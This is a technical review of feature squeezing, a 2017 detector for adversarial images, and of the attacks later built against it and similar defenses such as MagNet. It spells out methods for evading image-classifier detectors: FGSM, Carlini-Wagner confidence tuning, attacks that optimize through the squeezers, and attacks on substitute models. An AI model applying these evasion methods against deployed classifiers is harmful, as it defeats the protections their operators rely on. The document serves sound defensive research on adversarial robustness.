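# Feature squeezing and the debate over detecting adversarial examples

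## How feature squeezing works and where it stood among the defenses of 2017

Feature squeezing is a method for detecting images that someone has altered to fool a classifier. It runs the classifier on an image before and after removing detail with a simple fixed operation, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ too much. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed it for deep neural networks in *Feature Squeezing*, and Xu presented the final version at the NDSS security symposium in San Diego in February 2018.

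The tampered images are adversarial examples: inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong. In the best-known case a faint pattern of noise, added to a photograph of a panda, makes a network answer "gibbon", while a person still sees a panda. Attackers compute such patterns. Training a network already involves working out how its error changes with each of its weights, and the same calculus gives the change in error for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that makes the error grow,

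$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(g(x), y))$$

where $g(x)$ is the network's prediction, $y$ the correct label, $J$ the error and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which every pixel moves. Stronger attacks take many small steps, or solve an optimization problem that trades the size of the change against its effect. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular one.

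Researchers have no good formula for what people notice, so they use three crude measures of how "slightly" an image has changed. L0 is the number of changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L-infinity is the largest change to any pixel. These measures can give very different results. In a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. Turning four black pixels white gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 2 and an L-infinity of 1. FGSM is an L-infinity attack. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which picks out the most influential pixels and pushes them to an extreme value, is an L0 attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built strong attacks for all three measures.

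Attackers also differ in what they know. A static attacker has full access to the classifier but does not account for any defense around it (Xu, Evans and Qi call this attacker "oblivious" in their conference slides). An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it.

Weilin Xu worked with David Evans and Yanjun Qi at the University of Virginia, and studied malware classifiers before turning to image classifiers. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016), Xu, Qi and Evans used genetic programming, a trial-and-error search modeled on evolution, to mutate 500 malicious PDF files. The malware classifiers PDFrate and Hidost each rated a working variant of every file as benign.

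### The premise: more input than the task needs

In the PDF study, the authors attributed the failure to superficial features, which an attacker can change without affecting what the malware does. Feature squeezing applies the same reasoning to images. An 8-bit grayscale pixel can take 256 values, and a 24-bit color pixel about 16 million, yet people can easily read black-and-white pictures. Xu and his coauthors argued that input spaces are far larger than the task requires, and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities to construct adversarial examples.

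Feature squeezing had some theory behind it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) proved that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses even one feature the human judge does not need is open to attack, however accurate it is. The attacker can change the input along that feature without the judge noticing.

Some kinds of images contain more unneeded detail than others. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues cut MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 8 bits per pixel to 1, and accuracy fell from 99.30% to 99.24%, or six more errors in 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, their network's accuracy fell from 92.57% to 91.76% at 5 bits per color channel and to 34.40% at 1 bit. Retraining on 1-bit photographs raised accuracy to 77.00%, so they still contain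 much of the information needed to classify them, but not all of it.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) complicated the premise further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which showed that networks also rely on patterns that predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. They did not claim that every adversarial example arises this way, but when one does, a squeezer cannot remove the weakness without discarding useful detail.

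### The squeezers

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to fewer levels. To reduce pixel values between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, multiply by $2^i - 1$, round to the nearest whole number, and divide by the same number. At 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. At 4 bits, there are 16 levels, each 1/15 (about 0.067) from the next.

Suppose an attacker working against the 4-bit version raises a pixel from 0.60 to 0.62. Multiplying by 15 gives 9.0 and 9.3, which both round to 9. Dividing by 15 then gives 0.60 in both cases, so the change disappears. If the attacker instead raises a pixel from 0.62 to 0.64, the products are 9.3 and 9.6, which round to 9 and 10. Dividing by 15 gives 0.60 and about 0.667, so the change grows from 0.02 to about 0.067.

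Rounding deletes most small changes and enlarges the rest. If pixel values lie evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.02 crosses a rounding boundary about three times in ten, and the average size of the change stays the same. How well rounding works therefore depends on where the values lie. Handwritten digits are close to ideal because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Under the 1-bit filter, a shift of less than 0.25 has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.25 or above 0.75. Photographs have values all along the scale, so some are always close to a boundary.

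Median smoothing slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. At the borders, feature squeezing mirrors the image to fill the window. If all nine pixels in a 3-by-3 patch of dark background are near 0.10 and an attacker sets the middle one to 1.0, the altered value goes to the end of the sorted list and the median is still about 0.10. Photographers use the same filter to remove salt-and-pepper noise, the stray black and white dots that a faulty sensor leaves.

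For each small patch of an image, non-local means searches a wider area for similar patches and replaces the patch with their weighted average, giving the closest matches the most weight. Random disturbances tend to cancel in the average, and the method preserves edges better than a plain blur does. "Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" uses it only on color images.

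The squeezers suit different attacks. An L0 attacker can change only a limited number of pixels but can change each by any amount, so it makes sense to change a few as much as possible. Rounding doesn't help, because a pixel at 1.0 stays at 1.0, but a median filter discards it as an outlier. An L-infinity attacker changes nearly every pixel slightly, which leaves the median filter few unchanged neighbors to use, so rounding works better. The match is loose in practice, and Xu and colleagues found several attacks on which quite different squeezers did about equally well. The main reason to use more than one squeezer is that whoever runs a classifier cannot know which attack is coming.

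In a Stanford talk titled *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, Evans, Xu and Qi (2017) conjectured that for any attack method that limits the distance between the original and the altered input, some squeezer exists that accurately detects the altered inputs. The intuition is that if two images are close enough together, some squeezer will map both to the same image. However, the conjecture allows the squeezer to depend on the attack method, while a defender has to choose a deployed detector's squeezers before the attacker chooses a method.

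### From predictions to a score

An image classifier of this kind outputs a list of probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. Feature squeezing compares the list for the original image with the list for each squeezed version, using the L1 distance: take the difference for each class, drop the signs, and add. The detection score is the largest of these distances,

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \max_k \, \lVert g(x) - g(s_k(x)) \rVert_1$$

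where $s_k$ is the $k$-th squeezer. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions with no overlap at all.

Say a classifier with three classes gives an image the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). After bit-depth reduction it gives (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), and after median smoothing (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). The distance from the original probabilities is 0.65 + 0.65 + 0 = 1.30 after bit-depth reduction and 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.30 after smoothing. The detector uses the larger distance, so at a threshold of 1.14, roughly the value for CIFAR-10 in the original paper, it rejects the image, even though the distance after smoothing is below the threshold.

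The paper sets the threshold using only legitimate images, at the score that about 5% of them exceed, so that the detector would wrongly reject about that share of clean images. In EvadeML-Zoo, the code released with the paper, a single line specifies the MNIST detector's settings: a 1-bit filter, a 2-by-2 median filter, the L1 distance and a false positive rate of 0.05. The first version of the paper also used adversarial examples to tune the threshold. Dropping them matters because a threshold fitted to known attacks may not suit an unknown one. Known attacks still influenced the choice of squeezers, since the paper compared several combinations and kept the one that detected best across the attacks tested.

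On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, which means that squeezing hardly alters the prediction on a clean digit, and even the 0.30 in the example above would be about a hundred times too high. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.1402, which means that squeezing moves more than half of the probability to other classes for about one clean photograph in twenty. A threshold that high also misses some real disagreements between the two predictions. If rounding had produced (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) in the example, the most likely class would have changed, but the score would have been 1.00 and the image would have passed.

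### The defenses of 2017

Most earlier defenses changed the model. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Xu and colleagues estimated that this at least doubles the computation needed for training. It also depends on the trainer having anticipated the attacker's method. Gradient masking tries to leave attackers without a usable gradient, for example by penalizing steep gradients during training. Another form of gradient masking, defensive distillation, trains a network on softened labels and then replaces its last layer with a harder one. Two separate studies had already defeated defensive distillation.

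Input transformations change a model's input without changing the model. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had tried JPEG compression, which at very low quality undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples. Squeezers are also input transformations. They take little computation and need no retraining, and an operator can put one in front of a model that has already been through adversarial training.

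Detectors let the model make its mistake and try to notice that something is wrong with the input. Xu and colleagues sorted the existing ones into three families:

- Sample statistics. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues tested whether a batch of inputs came from the same distribution as clean data, which works for large groups but not for a single image. Reuben Feinman and colleagues measured how far an input lies from clean examples in the network's inner layers, which is expensive and misses adversarial examples that lie close by.
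- A trained detector. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a second small network to the classifier and trained it to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. Grosse's group added an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier itself. Both need large numbers of adversarial examples, and both risk learning the habits of the attacks in the training set.
- Prediction inconsistency. Feinman's group switched off random parts of the network, collected many predictions for one input, and took disagreement among them as a sign of attack.

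Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017. Feature squeezing detects adversarial examples through prediction inconsistency, but it varies the input, whereas Feinman's group varied the model. *AEGIS* (2026) still lists it among detectors that exploit the instability of adversarial examples under harmless transformations, and *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it one of the best-established detectors that filter an image and compare the outputs.

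Feature squeezing's closest relative at the time was *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), which was based on the idea that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. Meng and Chen approximated that surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained only on clean images. Because an autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of image better than strange ones, one MagNet detector rejects any input with a large reconstruction error.

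Some adversarial examples lie too near the surface for that to work. For these, Meng and Chen added a detector that runs the classifier on both the input and its reconstruction and measures how far apart the two predictions are. This is very nearly feature squeezing, but with a learned filter instead of a fixed one and Jensen-Shannon divergence (another measure of the difference between probability distributions) instead of L1 distance. If the input is accepted, MagNet classifies the reconstruction, since reconstructing the input may have removed any remaining tampering, while feature squeezing keeps the prediction on the original.

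Feature squeezing and MagNet both set their thresholds on clean data. But MagNet's filter has to be learned afresh for each dataset, and a learned filter has smooth gradients throughout, which an attacker who knows its weights can follow. Meng and Chen reported that Carlini's attack succeeded every time against their own reconstruction step. They responded by training many autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picking one at random for each use. Against an attacker who knew everything except the weights, this raised accuracy from 0 to 80%. Feature squeezing's median filter has no weights to keep secret. Its rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops a naive gradient attack, but an attacker can get around that by leaving the rounding out when computing the attack.

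### Why the authors proposed a detector

Although the 1-bit filter cleans up digits well, Xu and colleagues advised against simply squeezing every image and trusting the classifier's answer. They demonstrated the risk with an attack that sets every pixel to either 0.499 or 0.501, which looks like uniform gray to a person. The filter rounds each 0.499 to black and each 0.501 to white, enlarging a difference of 0.002 to the full range of the scale, even though rounding erased a change of 0.02 in the earlier example. An attacker can therefore hide any black-and-white picture in the gray, and the classifier will receive it in full.

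The detector should catch this trick because it also runs the classifier on the unsqueezed gray image, and the authors expected the two predictions to differ by more than the threshold allows. A squeezer used alone must restore the correct label, but in a detector it only has to move the prediction far enough to exceed the threshold. The system returns the original prediction for every image it accepts, so squeezing cannot turn a correct prediction on a clean image into a wrong one, although the system does refuse to classify some clean images.

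An adaptive attacker must then make the classifier get the original image wrong while keeping its predictions on all the squeezed versions close to that wrong answer. Xu and colleagues judged this to be much harder than finding an ordinary adversarial example, but when they first made this claim, they had tested only static attackers.

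## Tests of feature squeezing itself, by its authors and its critics

### Static attacks

For the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues ran eleven static attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were untargeted: FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value; and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. The other eight came from running JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks twice each, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class the network rated least likely.

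Each attack started from the same 100 images per dataset that the network had classified correctly. The authors dropped DeepFool on MNIST because the images it produced were unrecognizable, and JSMA on ImageNet because their machine ran out of memory. They added an equal number of clean images, set the threshold on one half and measured detection on the other.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Detection rate in the MagNet comparison | False positive rate in the MagNet comparison |
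|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 3.98% | 78.75% | 0.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 61.88% | 1.28% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% | not tested | not tested |

The detection rates count only adversarial examples that fooled the network. The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attempts, which could help an operator notice an attacker who is still searching for one that works. On ImageNet, the false positive rate was 8.33%, well over the 5% target, so a threshold that worked for one set of clean photographs worked less well for another.

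For the comparison with MagNet, the authors raised their thresholds until the two systems had the same false positive rates. MagNet detected 95.61% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 50.46% on CIFAR-10, so each system did better on one dataset. The drop in feature squeezing's own detection rates at the higher thresholds is more important, because attacks are presumably rare. If 10 of every 10,000 images were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector at its usual threshold would flag about eight of them, along with about 490 clean images. An operator who finds that too many false alarms has to raise the threshold and accept the lower detection rate.

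The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven are Carlini-Wagner attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the detector caught at least 98% of each kind, but only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples and 55.0% of successful BIM examples. On ImageNet it caught 43.4% of successful FGSM examples and 64.4% of successful BIM examples. Each of these rates is based on about 50 images at most, and they slightly overstate the detector's performance because the same attacks guided the choice of squeezers.

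Xu and colleagues were surprised that two of the oldest attacks did best against the detector, and suspected that their larger changes were the reason. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM. On CIFAR-10, the BIM images had a mean L2 distortion of 0.368 and a mean L-infinity distortion of 0.008. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack aimed at the next class had larger distortions, 0.446 and 0.012, yet the detector caught it 98% of the time. A likelier reason is that BIM doesn't stop when the label changes. It keeps increasing the error until its steps run out, so its images can end up well inside the wrong class. The detector's weakness against BIM matters because BIM's descendant, projected gradient descent, became a standard test. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) treated BIM and projected gradient descent as one method and made it their default attack.

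The detector succeeds mostly because squeezing restores an adversarial image's correct label. On CIFAR-10, a 2-by-2 median filter alone raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 2.27% to 77.27%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter restored the correct label for every Carlini-Wagner L-infinity example but for none of the L0 examples.

The filter also combined well with adversarial training, though the test used an attack that was not designed to counter the filter. When the attack could change MNIST pixels by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training, an adversarially trained network was right 14.84% of the time, an ordinary network with the 1-bit filter 87.60%, and the adversarially trained network with the filter 94.21%. The filter's benefit is expected, because a nearly black pixel brightened by 0.4 still rounds to black.

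### Confident errors

The Carlini-Wagner results had appeared earlier in a short note from May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. In it, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a detector that used only a 2-by-2 median filter. For each dataset they used 6,000 clean images and 6,000 adversarial ones, made by attacking the first 1,000 images in six ways. The detector's accuracy was 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly rejected 20% of clean images. They attributed the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the image classifier, whose predictions they considered unstable because it classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly.

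They also explained that this simple filter worked against the strongest attacks then known because those attacks change an image as little as possible, and squeezing easily removes such small changes. This suggests that an attacker could get around the defense by changing the image a little more than necessary.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, did that in March 2018. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting, $\kappa$, that determines how far it goes past the point of error. In its targeted form, the attack minimizes the distortion plus a multiple of

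$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's raw score for class $j$, before conversion to a probability, and $t$ is the target. The attack gains by widening the target's lead over its nearest rival until that lead reaches $\kappa$, and gains nothing after that.

A network with two classes shows why this defeats squeezing. Its probability for the wrong class depends only on the lead $m$, as $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose squeezing the image reduces the lead by 15. With $\kappa$ at 10, the lead falls from 10 to −5, the probability of the wrong class falls from over 99.99% to 0.7%, and the detection score is almost 2. With $\kappa$ at 40, the lead falls from 40 to 25, the probability stays almost exactly 1, and the score is practically zero. Even with the strict MNIST threshold of 0.0029, the image escapes detection if the lead after squeezing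 stays above about 6.5.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect of random noise in the same way. A slight disturbance returns an image to its original class if it lies just across the boundary between two classes, but an image deep inside the wrong class stays there.

Sharma and Chen used the same networks and thresholds as Xu's group, and started from $\kappa = 10$, the setting in the original tests. These are their results for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, on 100 random images per dataset:

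| Dataset | Confidence setting | Attack success | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

The untargeted attack reached the 32% in the first CIFAR-10 row without any extra confidence. The targeted versions never succeeded at the same setting, and the final feature squeezing paper had tested the Carlini-Wagner attacks only in targeted form.

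A related attack, EAD, did better than Carlini-Wagner at low confidence. It also penalizes L1 distortion, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favors changing fewer pixels. On MNIST at $\kappa = 20$, untargeted EAD succeeded 80% of the time with a mean L2 distortion of 2.77, compared with 15% for Carlini-Wagner. None of these attacks includes a term for the detector, so they are static in design, although an attacker who raises $\kappa$ until the images evade the detector is already learning from the defense.

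Sharma and Chen described their examples as having "minimal visual distortion", which is fair for most of the range on CIFAR-10. An L2 of 0.71, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, changes each value by about 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and an L2 of 1.42 changes each by between 6 and 7. But the largest changes to single values were bigger. Roth's group allowed 8 steps per value on CIFAR-10, or 0.03, and the Carlini-Wagner attack stayed close to that limit only at its lowest setting.

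The claim is much harder to accept on MNIST. An L2 of 3.59 is equivalent to turning 13 black pixels fully white, and a mean L-infinity of 0.83 means that at least one pixel in the typical image moved most of the way across the scale. An iterated FGSM attack, essentially BIM, reached 100% on MNIST only with a mean L2 of 10.17, equal to reversing about 103 of the 784 pixels. Sharma and Chen conceded that those images were clearly distorted. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reached 100% without changing any value by more than about 0.07.

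### An attack built for the detector

By then, He, Wei and colleagues at Berkeley had attacked an early version of the detector directly. Their June 2017 paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one, with feature squeezing as the first case. They began by attacking each squeezer separately, using a modified Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

Median smoothing gave no protection. An attacker can include the filter in the network and optimize through it. On MNIST, this attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 1.29 against a 3-by-3 filter, slightly less than the 1.38 needed against the undefended network. Against a 5-by-5 filter it needed only 0.61, so heavier smoothing made the attack easier.

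Rounding was harder to attack because it has no useful gradient. He and colleagues left it out while optimizing, then tested each intermediate image on the real system, with rounding, and kept those that still fooled it. They repeated the search from several random starting points. The method is not guaranteed to succeed, but it did so on every MNIST image at 1 bit, with a mean L2 distortion of 3.86, and on every CIFAR-10 image at 3 bits, with a mean of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without the defense.

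For the full detector, the attacker needs one more term in the objective. In slides for the NDSS talk, Xu and colleagues summarized it as

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert g(x') - t \rVert + \lambda\, \Delta(x, x') + k \cdot \mathrm{score}(x')$$

where the terms stand for the wrong prediction, the distortion and the detection score, and $\lambda$ and $k$ set their relative weights. The optimizer took gradients from the original and the smoothed image only, and He's group again tested the candidates on the complete system. They kept an MNIST image only if its score was below 0.3076, the threshold in the first version of the feature squeezing paper.

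The attack succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST the mean L2 distortion was 4.76, about three and a half times the undefended figure. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, nearly three times the undefended figure but only about 3 steps per value. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had a mean detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the untouched originals. The attacked images therefore looked less suspicious on average than the originals, and no threshold on the score could have separated them properly.

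Oddly, the combined detector on CIFAR-10 took 36% less distortion to defeat than rounding alone. According to the slides by He and colleagues, this is because an attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest component completely. For example, the network might give the wrong label a probability of 52% on the attacked image and 45% on the rounded version, with the rest going to the right label. Rounding has restored the correct answer, but the distance between the predictions is only 0.14, so the system accepts the image with the wrong label. On MNIST, however, the combination took 23% more distortion to defeat than rounding alone.

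In the June version, He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defenses does not significantly improve robustness. In the published workshop version, they wrote that it "does not automatically improve" robustness and that future work might find an effective combination. Both versions gave the same feature squeezing results and concluded that the detector was at best marginally stronger than rounding alone. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because testing three defenses can disprove a general promise of improvement but can't show that every combination fails.

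### The authors' reply

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code from He's group and ran it against their own final MNIST detector, which used a threshold of 0.0029. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack. They also ran targeted attacks, which He's group had not tried on the detector, and later added a randomized version of the 1-bit filter.

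| Test on MNIST | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Same attack, changes clipped to 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomized cutoff, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Randomized cutoff, attack on three cutoffs | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%, which the authors attributed to a different network and a much lower threshold. Both explanations are reasonable. The lower threshold also closes the gap in the example above, because the two predictions must now agree almost exactly. Still, the attack is a serious problem for the defense, since it takes about 20 seconds per image and works on two images in three.

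Their main objection was that He's attack could change pixels without limit, and an attacker with enough freedom can turn any image into anything. Some of the resulting digits were unrecognizable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit on MNIST, the attack almost never succeeded.

However, these examples were clipped to the limit after the attack had finished, not optimized within it. An L2 attack concentrates its changes where they have the most effect, and the mean L-infinity of the successful untargeted examples was 0.79. Clipping a change of 0.79 to 0.3 removes most of its effect, and the attack can't then adjust other pixels to compensate. An attack designed for the limit would bring the image back within it after every step and continue optimizing, as Yu and colleagues describe for projected gradient descent. The 1% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker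 could achieve at 0.3.

The static tests suggest that the bound is loose. BIM used roughly the same limit and was not adapted to the detector, yet about 2% of its successful MNIST examples evaded detection. That 2% is a single image, so the comparison is weak, but an attacker who knows about the detector should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The network also still misclassified 13% of the BIM images with the 1-bit filter in place, so changes of 0.3 can survive the rounding.

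The 0.3 limit is also hard to reconcile with the authors' own tests. In six of the ten static attacks on MNIST, the mean L-infinity was between 0.66 and 1.00, above the limit, but they counted those images as valid adversarial examples when reporting a 98.15% detection rate. The successful untargeted adaptive examples had a mean L2 of 2.80, slightly below the 2.87 of the static Carlini-Wagner L2 attack aimed at the next class.

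A better argument for the defense on MNIST is that most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white, so changes of 0.3 leave the rounded image close to the original, and the network usually reads it correctly. The attacker must then make the network misread the unrounded image without making its predictions on the two images disagree, and few changes within the limit can do both. An attack optimized within the limit might well do better than 1% and still fail on most digits. This argument does not apply to photographs.

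The authors randomized the filter so that an attacker could not predict the exact cutoff between black and white, which they drew from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. A pixel that an attacker has set to 0.52 to make it white turns black if the cutoff is 0.55. Randomizing the cutoff reduced the unclipped success rates to about 17%, 16% and 8%.

The authors then strengthened the attack by optimizing against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a range that covers about nine draws in ten. The success rates rose to about 47%, 35% and 29%. Distortion also increased, with the mean L2 of the untargeted examples rising from 2.80 to 3.63. The rate for the least likely class is higher than the 24% the original attack achieved against the fixed detector, which suggests that a stronger attack was possible against that detector too. An attacker could also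 use more than three cutoffs.

In their NDSS slides, Xu and colleagues concluded that feature squeezing gives the defense an advantage in the arms race with an adaptive attacker, but their paper leaves robustness to such attackers for further investigation. The MNIST results do support the claim that an adaptive attacker needs more time and has to distort the image more.

The reply contains no evidence for color images, and the evidence from elsewhere is unfavorable. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is far more permissive than the MNIST one, and the images that He's group produced had a mean score of 0.168, far below it. Their target lacked the non-local means filter and used 3-bit rounding instead of the final detector's 5-bit, so the result doesn't transfer exactly. Yu and colleagues later tested detectors on ImageNet with adaptive attacks optimized within an L-infinity limit, and described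 feature squeezing as one of two representative methods. They reported that earlier detectors caught 0% of such attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, while their own caught 49% in the worst case.

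## Attacks on similar defenses and what they imply for feature squeezing

The two best-known critiques of defenses from this period are *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). Neither tested feature squeezing, so how much they imply about it depends on how closely it resembles the defenses they broke.

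### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, from the first seven papers to propose any, against three kinds of attacker. The first was the static attacker. The second knew everything about the detector, including its trained weights. The third knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it, but not the weights. This attacker trains a copy of the detector and attacks that, expecting the resulting images to fool the original too, as adversarial examples often do.

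Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than believed even against the static attacker. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The attacks worked by putting the detector into the objective. Suppose a detector gives an image a raw score $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier's raw scores $Z_F(x)$ for $N$ classes to make a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial":

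$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

When the detector flags an image, the multiplier exceeds 1 and $G$ outputs the extra class. Otherwise $G$ outputs the classifier's usual answer. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ output the target class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector that was a separate neural network, this attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with about 10% more distortion than was needed against an undefended network.

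Two of the ten defenses closely resemble feature squeezing. The simpler one, from Xin Li and Fuxin Li, blurs each image by averaging over 3-by-3 windows before classifying it. The blur undid 80% of low-confidence static attacks, and high-confidence attacks needed three times the distortion to work despite it. But this averaging is equivalent to a convolutional layer, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the combined network. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the mean distortion did not increase. He and colleagues had found much the same thing when they optimized through a median filter, even though median smoothing does not average pixels.

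The other similar defense is the dropout detector from Feinman's group, which also relies on prediction inconsistency. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off, added up the variances of the predicted probabilities, and rejected the image if the total was too high. It caught 75% of static Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack put this total into the extra-class formula above, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

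Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their own objective. The detector computes its total from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude while the raw scores vary much less, so no single weighting of the attack's terms worked throughout the search. They then dropped the detector's total from the objective. They fixed several random versions of the network and pushed the raw scores of all of them toward the same wrong label, since versions that agree produce little variance. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it raised the mean L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still invisible. They considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

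Feature squeezing's detection score also comes from probabilities, and the attack that Xu and colleagues reused in their reply penalizes that score directly, much as the failed dropout attack did. The dropout episode suggests a better attack, which is to push the original image and every squeezed version toward the same wrong label until that label has a wide lead on each. With the ten classes of MNIST, a lead of 9 in the raw scores on every version guarantees a detection score below the threshold of 0.0029. Xu and colleagues did not try this, so their figure of 68% may be no better a measure of the defense than the 60% was of dropout.

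Carlini and Wagner closed with rules for anyone proposing a defense:

- Test it with a strong iterative attack, not only with FGSM or JSMA.
- Show that an attacker who knows the defense cannot evade it.
- Use more than MNIST.
- Report both detection and false positive rates, preferably including the detection rate at 1% false positives.
- Release the code, which seven of the ten had not done.

The rule about MNIST came from cases like Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which analyzed statistical components of the pixels. It worked on MNIST digits because the borders of clean images are almost always black, and attacks leave faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

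Xu and colleagues followed several of these rules, but they reported their main detection rates at a false positive rate of about 5% and ran their adaptive tests only on MNIST.

### MagNet

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (November 2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, the defense most similar to feature squeezing. They assumed the attacker knew the classifier's weights but not those of MagNet's autoencoders, which Meng and Chen had relied on keeping secret. They trained 32 autoencoders to stand in for the defender's 16. Their objective combined the distortion, the classifier's error on the output of every stand-in, and a penalty for each stand-in detector that flagged the image. They also made their detectors stricter than the defender's, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that images that passed them would probably also pass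 the defender's.

The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.25 compared with 1.64 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on all images, with a mean distortion of 0.45 compared with 0.30. The released code did not include a CIFAR-10 version of the defense, so they wrote one from Meng and Chen's description.

The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to feature squeezing because that version of MagNet also compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on its reconstruction. This comparison did not protect it, even from an attacker who had to guess the filter. Feature squeezing has no weights to hide, so its one remaining advantage over MagNet is that rounding lacks smooth gradients.

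### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined defenses that depend on this kind of difference. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defense's design deprives attack algorithms of usable gradients while the adversarial examples remain. They described three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defense includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative.
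- Stochastic gradients come from random defenses. A gradient computed for one random draw can mislead an attacker about the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defense feeds its output back through many rounds of computation, and the gradient grows or shrinks along the way until it is useless.

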